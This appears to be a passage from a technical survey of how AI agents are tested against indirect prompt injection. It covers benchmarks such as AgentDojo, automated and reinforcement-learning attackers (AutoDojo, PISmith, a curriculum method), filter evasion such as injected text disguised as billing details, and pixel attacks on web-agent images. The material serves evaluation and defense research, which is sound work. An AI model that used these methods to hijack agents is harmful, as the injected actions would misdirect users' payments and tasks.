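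- **Place.** Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, let the adversary insert text into a document but not alter the rest of it, because extensive changes would arouse suspicion.
- **Length.** The place often settles this. A payment reference holds a few words and a web page holds thousands.
- **Knowledge.** The adversary may or may not know the user's request, the surrounding document and the defense.
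- **Attempts.** It matters how many the adversary gets and what it learns from each.

A hijack rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the adversary's task. It is hard to interpret without knowing what information the adversary has and how many attempts it gets. The adversary in *AutoDojo* knows neither the user's request nor the defense. It learns only how often its text succeeded, and it gets six rewrites. He et al. test their defended agents with searches that use the agent's actions as feedback after every attempt and get about 250 attempts per case.

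Neither adversary uses gradients. Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot adjust them in small steps along a gradient, and the tool calls between the planted text and the final action are not differentiable. Ma and colleagues cite experiments by Hofer and colleagues in which black-box search beat a gradient method on agent tasks. That result does not necessarily indicate masked gradients, because gradient methods may simply be poor at searching text.

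### How AgentDojo scores an agent

Most of the tests below use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, or AgentDyn, a 2026 extension with longer and more open-ended tasks. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, each pairing a user task with an adversary's goal. The bank's 16 user tasks and nine adversary goals, for example, make 144 cases.

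In this closed-loop test, the agent runs its full cycle of tool calls, the calls change the simulated accounts and mailboxes, and the benchmark then checks their state. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) point out in *PISmith* that the adversary succeeds only if the agent picks the correct tool and fills in valid details, such as the exact recipient and amount. An agent that only says it will make the payment does not count as hijacked.

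Every attacked run gets two separate scores, one for whether the agent finished the user's task and one for whether it carried out the adversary's. It can do both, or neither. Runs without an attack provide a third score. He and colleagues report all three for a small open model, Qwen3-4B, under a fixed attack that imitates the formatting a model uses to tell speakers apart:

| Defense | Hijacked | User's task finished under attack | User's task finished without attack |
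|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard | 0.2% | 16.2% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.0% | 33.8% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE | 1.4% | 58.1% | 65.0% |

PromptGuard is a classifier that throws out suspicious tool results. It has the lowest hijack rate, but it also throws out the user's data, so an attacker who only wanted to stop the agent from working would still succeed. CaMeL plans the agent's actions from the user's request alone and lets a second model, which has no tools, read the untrusted text. PIPETTE retrains the agent to recognize planted instructions and continue with its task.

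A low hijack rate can also mean that the agent is too weak to carry out the adversary's task. Ma and colleagues left out the office workspace because their agents completed neither the user's task nor the adversary's in 52.9% of its cases.

### Tailored attacks and repeated attempts

AgentDojo came with a set of fixed attack texts, and the US AI Safety Institute showed in January 2025 that testing with these alone could understate an agent's vulnerability. In its tests of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest ready-made attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases, while the strongest attack that red teamers developed against that agent did so in 81%.

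The institute also repeated an attack 25 times, which raised its average success rate over five adversary goals from 57% to 80%. Repetition helps because a language model's output varies at random, so text that fails once may work the next time. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

For s = 0.57 and k = 25, this is practically 100%. The measured rate reached only 80% because attempts at some goals succeeded nearly every time and attempts at others almost never did. A tester therefore has to measure the success rate over many attempts, because it can't be calculated from the average rate for one attempt.

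Public competitions have since produced far more attempts. In the Agent Red Teaming competition of 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, some through planted text and some directly in the chat. Just over 60,000 succeeded, or about 3%, but nearly all the agents could be made to break most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 tries.

A later competition covered only indirect injection and tested whether attackers could hijack an agent without the user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that no model resisted every attack.

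The realistic number of attempts depends on the target. A single hotel review can reach thousands of agents, and each reading is a new attempt. An attacker who emails one executive may get one or two attempts before a person or a filter notices.

### Rewriting by a model

Competitions are slow and hard to repeat, so researchers have automated the work. *AutoDojo* uses a language model to rewrite the planted text. It takes one adversary goal at a time and scores each text by the number of user requests, out of all those that lead the agent to the same document, for which the agent carries out the goal. The search runs as follows:

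1. It scores some starting texts from earlier attacks and ranks them.
2. The model studies the ranking and suggests why some texts worked, why others failed and what kind of defense might be active.
3. It writes one new text, usually by changing one thing about a successful text or combining two of them.
4. The benchmark runs the agent on the new text and adds its score to the ranking.
5. After six rounds, the search returns the best text it has written.

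If the same kind of change stops helping, the search forces the model to try another approach.

PIGuard is a filter that scores each sentence and deletes those that look like instructions. The fixed attack never got past it, but *AutoDojo* raised the hijack rate on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, from zero to 28.0%. In one example, the rewritten text looked like ordinary billing details and contained no sentence that read as a command. PIGuard passed it on unchanged, and the agent paid the adversary.

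PIGuard and a similar filter also reduced the share of tasks that agents finished when there was no attack, by a quarter to a half. Defenses that restrict what the agent may do, instead of what it may read, worked better. Progent, which derives a list of permitted actions from the user's request, kept the hijack rate to 7.7%.

Ma and colleagues also sorted user tasks by how much they leave to outside text. With PIGuard in place, *AutoDojo* hijacked 17.3% of cases in which the user specified the action and all its details, but 54.2% of those in which the user left the action itself open, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. The second figure is uncertain because it comes from only 24 cases, built from four user tasks. But the difference makes sense, and it raises the same question as the false camera frames. If a user tells the agent to do whatever a list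 says and an adversary adds an item, the text may not distinguish that item from the user's, so the agent would need to know who wrote it.

Giving the model more information weakened the search. When the team told the model why each attempt had failed and gave it PIGuard's internal scores, the hijack rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The model concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote texts that were too mild to influence the agent. The drop is therefore not evidence that the filter works well.

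### Training an attacker

A rewriting search starts over for each new goal. The alternative is to train a language model to write the attacks, after which it can produce a new one in a single pass. This is the text version of the learned adversaries for simulated robots, except that the reward comes from hijacking the agent instead of lowering its return. One training step of PISmith works as follows:

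1. The attacker model receives a user request, a document and an adversary goal, and writes K different texts.
2. The method inserts each text into the document and runs the agent, whose parameters stay fixed.
3. Text i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if the agent carries out the goal and 0 if it does not.
4. The method computes each text's advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ, where r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the K rewards.
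5. It updates the attacker model to make texts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative ones less likely.

The attacker started as Qwen3-4B, a very small model by current standards. The table compares it with the best fixed template and the best search method, counting one attempt per case. InjecAgent is a simpler benchmark that scores a single decision instead of a full run.

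| Attack | InjecAgent: GPT-4o-mini | InjecAgent: GPT-5-nano | AgentDojo: GPT-4o-mini | AgentDojo: GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best template | 3% | 0% | 23% | 2% |
| Best search | 40% | 18% | – | – |
| PISmith | 99% | 95% | 62% | 24% |

The trained attacker easily outperforms the others. Its results against GPT-5-nano also show that a single-decision test can greatly overstate an attack's success. PISmith got the agent to take one wrong step 95% of the time, but it succeeded only 24% of the time on AgentDojo, where the agent has to complete the adversary's task. The attackers for the two benchmarks were trained on different tasks, which may account for some of the gap.

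PISmith's AgentDojo figures are probably somewhat inflated, because Yin and colleagues trained it on the office workspace and tested it on the whole benchmark, including that workspace. But its 24% success rate against GPT-5-nano understates what the method can do, because adding tasks from AgentDyn to its training raised the rate to 52%.

### Why training stalls on strong targets

The advantage in step 4 compares texts within a group. If all K texts fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. The same happens if all K succeed. When each text succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group contains at least one success and one failure is

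1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

For K = 16 and s = 0.3, this is about 0.997, so nearly every group gives the attacker something to learn from. For s = 0.001, it is about 0.016, so the attacker needs about 63 groups, or about a thousand runs of the agent, to get a useful one. If s is zero, no group is useful and training never starts.

The formula has to be averaged over cases, because using the average of s in it can give a misleading result. If half the cases always succeed and the other half never do, s averages 0.5 but no group is useful.

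Rare successes can also stop the attacker from exploring, because it may produce little besides the first text that works. PISmith counters this with a bonus for varied output, which applies only when variety falls below a set level and grows when successes are scarce. It also gives rare successes more weight. In a group of 16 texts with one success, the success normally has an advantage of 3.87 and each failure has one of −0.26. Suppose PISmith starts boosting successes when fewer than a quarter of the texts succeed, and multiplies their advantage by at most five. With one success in 16, the multiplier is four, which raises the advantage from 3.87 to 15.5.

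Yin and colleagues tested the extra weight on successes and the variety bonus separately against a model trained to resist injection, using question-answering and document tasks instead of agent tasks. An attacker trained the standard way succeeded in 5% of attempts. Adding only the variety bonus raised that to 57%, and adding both raised it to 87%. Adding only the extra weight raised it to 9%, because weighting successes does little until the attacker produces some.

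### A curriculum of targets

Neither remedy helps when no attack succeeds. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, ran PISmith directly against two much stronger OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. PISmith never hijacked either model.

Their remedy is to train the same attacker on a series of increasingly robust agents. Before each stage, they freeze the attacker and check that it sometimes succeeds against the next target. If it never does, they look for an easier target to put in between. The table gives the hijack rates on AgentDyn with one attempt and with ten:

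| Targets in training | Against Luna: 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Against Terra: 1 attempt | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested model only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | – | – | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 69.6% | 93.8% | 18.3% | 45.0% |

The second and third rows have the same number of stages and differ only in the first target, so the choice of target explains the gap better than the amount of training. Attacks learned against GPT-4o-mini no longer work on newer models.

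The attacker trained on the GitHub tasks of AgentDyn, which also count toward the overall result. With ten attempts, it hijacked Terra in 58.3% of cases on those tasks and 31.7% on shopping tasks, which it had not trained on. So some of its skill is specific to the training tasks, but a good part transfers. With ten attempts and no further training, the attacker also hijacked six models it had not trained against, at rates from 21.8% for Gemini-3.6-flash to 95.4% for a DeepSeek model. The untrained attacker's rate was zero against five of the six and 0.2% against the other.

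One of the six was a version of Qwen3.6-27B with a defense called SecOPD, designed to withstand adaptive injection. In tests by He and colleagues, searches with about 250 attempts per case hijacked this model in at most 30% of 40 AgentDojo cases. The curriculum attacker had an 87.1% success rate against it on AgentDyn with ten attempts. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the benchmarks differ, but the lower one may partly reflect a weaker attacker, an untrained model with four billion parameters. The same may be true of PIPETTE's own version of Qwen3.6-27B, which those searches hijacked in only 5% of cases and which hasn't been tested against the curriculum attacker.

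### A comparison at equal effort

Is it better to rewrite or to train? Ma and colleagues gave *AutoDojo*, PISmith and three other attacks the same number of runs of the target agent. *AutoDojo* came out ahead against GPT-4o-mini with no defense and with most defenses:

| Defense | *AutoDojo* | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 23.1% |
| DataFilter | 33.4% | 5.7% |
| PIGuard | 28.0% | 18.1% |
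| Progent | 7.7% | 5.1% |

It lost on one defense, DRIFT, and tied with PISmith on another, ROPE.

However, the attacks were matched only on the number of times they ran the target. *AutoDojo* wrote its texts with Gemini-3.1-Pro, a large commercial model, while PISmith and RL-Hammer, another trained attacker, used models with four and eight billion parameters, respectively. *AutoDojo* also took some of its starting texts from RL-Hammer, so it benefited from that attack's search too. Replacing Gemini with either of two DeepSeek models lowered its success rate against PIGuard only slightly, to 26.2% and 24.9%, but the DeepSeek models are also strong general models.

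The equal budget was also far below what the trained attackers normally use. When the team trained both on their published schedules, PISmith improved substantially, though *AutoDojo* still did best against eight of the ten defenses. The equal-budget comparison is useful to a tester who pays for every run of the agent. It is a weaker guide to the agent's worst case, because *AutoDojo* was also still improving. Doubling its rounds from six to twelve raised its success rate against PIGuard from 28.0% to 30.8%.

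### Seven thousand attacks, but how many different ones?

Developers use successful attacks to retrain their agents. He and colleagues tested whether the tool that finds the most attacks also produces the best defense. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith against Qwen3-4B on 560 cases from AgentDyn. RL-Hammer hijacked the agent at least once in 33% of the cases and collected 4,282 working attacks, while PISmith succeeded in 69% and collected 7,132.

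The team used reinforcement learning to retrain one copy of the agent on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo cases with three attacks that neither had been trained on. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on the smaller collection in 11 cases and the copy trained on the larger one in 19.

They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with supervised training, in which the agent imitates correct runs. They also added a third collection from PIPETTE's own attacker. The entries give the number of hijacked cases out of 40 under the most successful attack:

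| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the worse defense in three of the four rows, but in two of those the difference is only one or two cases. Even the gap between 11 and 19 would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two agents were equally robust. These results show that more attacks don't reliably make a better defense, but they don't show that a larger collection does harm. The largest collection, PIPETTE's 8,299 attacks for Qwen3-4B, gave the best result.

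The rates also apply only to hard cases. The team picked these 40 because simple attacks had already worked on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

He and colleagues suspect that the tools keep finding the same attack in different words. An attacker that discovers one trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, can earn rewards by reusing it on hundreds of tasks. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their attacker satisfied its variety check by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant text. An agent retrained on a thousand versions of one trick may learn to resist only that trick.

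To measure variety of technique, the team had a language model describe how each attack works, without task details such as names and account numbers. They turned each description into a list of numbers x and looked for a small set of basic techniques, the columns of a matrix D, that could rebuild all the descriptions. For each description, the method picks weights γ that minimize

½ ‖x − Dγ‖² + λ Σₖ |γₖ|

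The first term makes the rebuilt description accurate and the second keeps the number of techniques small. A language model then grades, from 0 to 1, how well those techniques explain a new attack. The techniques in RL-Hammer's collection scored only about 0.2 on unseen attacks on Qwen3-4B, and collecting more attacks hardly raised the score. PISmith's score stayed flat or fell.

PIPETTE uses the grade to reward new techniques. A text that hijacks the agent gets a bonus of 1 minus its grade, so a new technique gets a bonus close to 1 and a reworded old one gets almost nothing. The method regularly rebuilds its set of techniques, which stops the attacker from repeating its latest discovery. PIPETTE scored about 0.6 on the same unseen attacks.

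This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Nobody has checked the grader against human judgment, and the collections differ in size and in how the tools sampled them. Retraining on equal-sized random samples from each collection would be a cleaner test. So would retraining on a varied collection after replacing most of it with rewordings of a few attacks.

The supervised rows in the table look better than the others, but supervised training also made the agent finish fewer user tasks, and an agent that rarely finishes tasks is hard to hijack. On AgentDojo, after supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-3.1-8B finished only 15% of user tasks without any attack, down from 40%. PIPETTE's full training method avoids this drop by rewarding each word of the agent's output that would be more likely if the agent had been told to ignore the planted text than if it had been told to obey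 it. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B finished 41% of the tasks.

### What developers test

Developers run the same cycle of attack and retraining on their own products. In December 2025, OpenAI described how it uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker to find injections for ChatGPT Atlas, its browser agent. The attacker can try a text on a simulated copy of the agent and read the agent's reasoning and actions before revising the text. Real attackers outside the company do not see that reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over them.

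In 2026, OpenAI also reported on GPT-Red, an internal attacker trained by self-play. Yin and colleagues note that OpenAI has not released the model or its training details, so other researchers can't repeat its tests or check how varied its attacks are.

Independent attackers offer some check on such claims. Meta says that version 1.3 of its Muse Spark model resists prompt injection better than version 1.2. Yin and colleagues tested both on AgentDyn, with ten attempts per case for the trained attackers and one for the template:

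| Attacker | Muse Spark 1.2 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 0% | 0% |
| Trained up to GPT-5.6-Terra | 35.5% | 22.0% |
| Trained further on Muse Spark 1.2 | 82.3% | 73.9% |

Both trained attackers did worse against the newer version, which supports Meta's claim. But the hijack rate fell by more than a third for the attacker trained on OpenAI's models and by only a tenth for the one trained on version 1.2. The upgrade would therefore give little protection against an adversary who had prepared on the old version. A developer who tested only with the template would have seen no difference between the versions and no problem with either.

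### Perturbed images on web pages

Some agents process images of web pages as well as text, so an adversary can alter pixels, and a norm can again limit the size of the change. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024), Chen Henry Wu and colleagues built 200 attack tasks on simulated shopping, classified-ad and forum sites. The adversary controls one image that takes up less than 5% of the page, such as the photograph in a seller's listing, and alters it too slightly for a person to notice. Under attack, agents built on the leading models of the time pursued the adversary's goal in up to 67% of cases. Those models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the method of analysis is still useful.

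A web agent may include a captioning model that describes each image in words, a main model that chooses the action, and an evaluator that judges the result and may ask for another try. Wu and colleagues drew these components as a graph, with arrows for the information passed between them, and measured how much of the adversary's influence each arrow carried.

Suppose a perturbed photograph makes the captioning model produce a false description in 90% of cases, and the main model acts on 70% of those descriptions. The attack then succeeds in 63% of cases. If a new main model acts on only 20% of the false descriptions, the attack's success rate falls to 18%, although the captioning model is as easy to fool as before. A tester who measured only the overall success rate would not know which component had improved, or that the captioning model still needed work.

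The graph also shows where an adversary can get gradients. The main model may be a commercial one that outsiders can't inspect, but the captioning model is often public. An adversary can then use white-box methods to perturb an image so that the captioning model describes it falsely. The main model reads this false description, so the pixel perturbation becomes an ordinary text injection.

Adding a component that checks an agent's work does not necessarily protect it from attack. An evaluator that sees only accurate information can catch a hijacked action and make the agent try again. But when Wu and colleagues attacked the evaluator too, the attack success rate was about 15% higher, in relative terms, than for an agent without an evaluator. For agents that use a value function to rank several possible actions, attacking that function raised the success rate by about 20%. Both components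 normally improve an agent's performance, so a developer who tested them only on unaltered pages would have good reason to add them.
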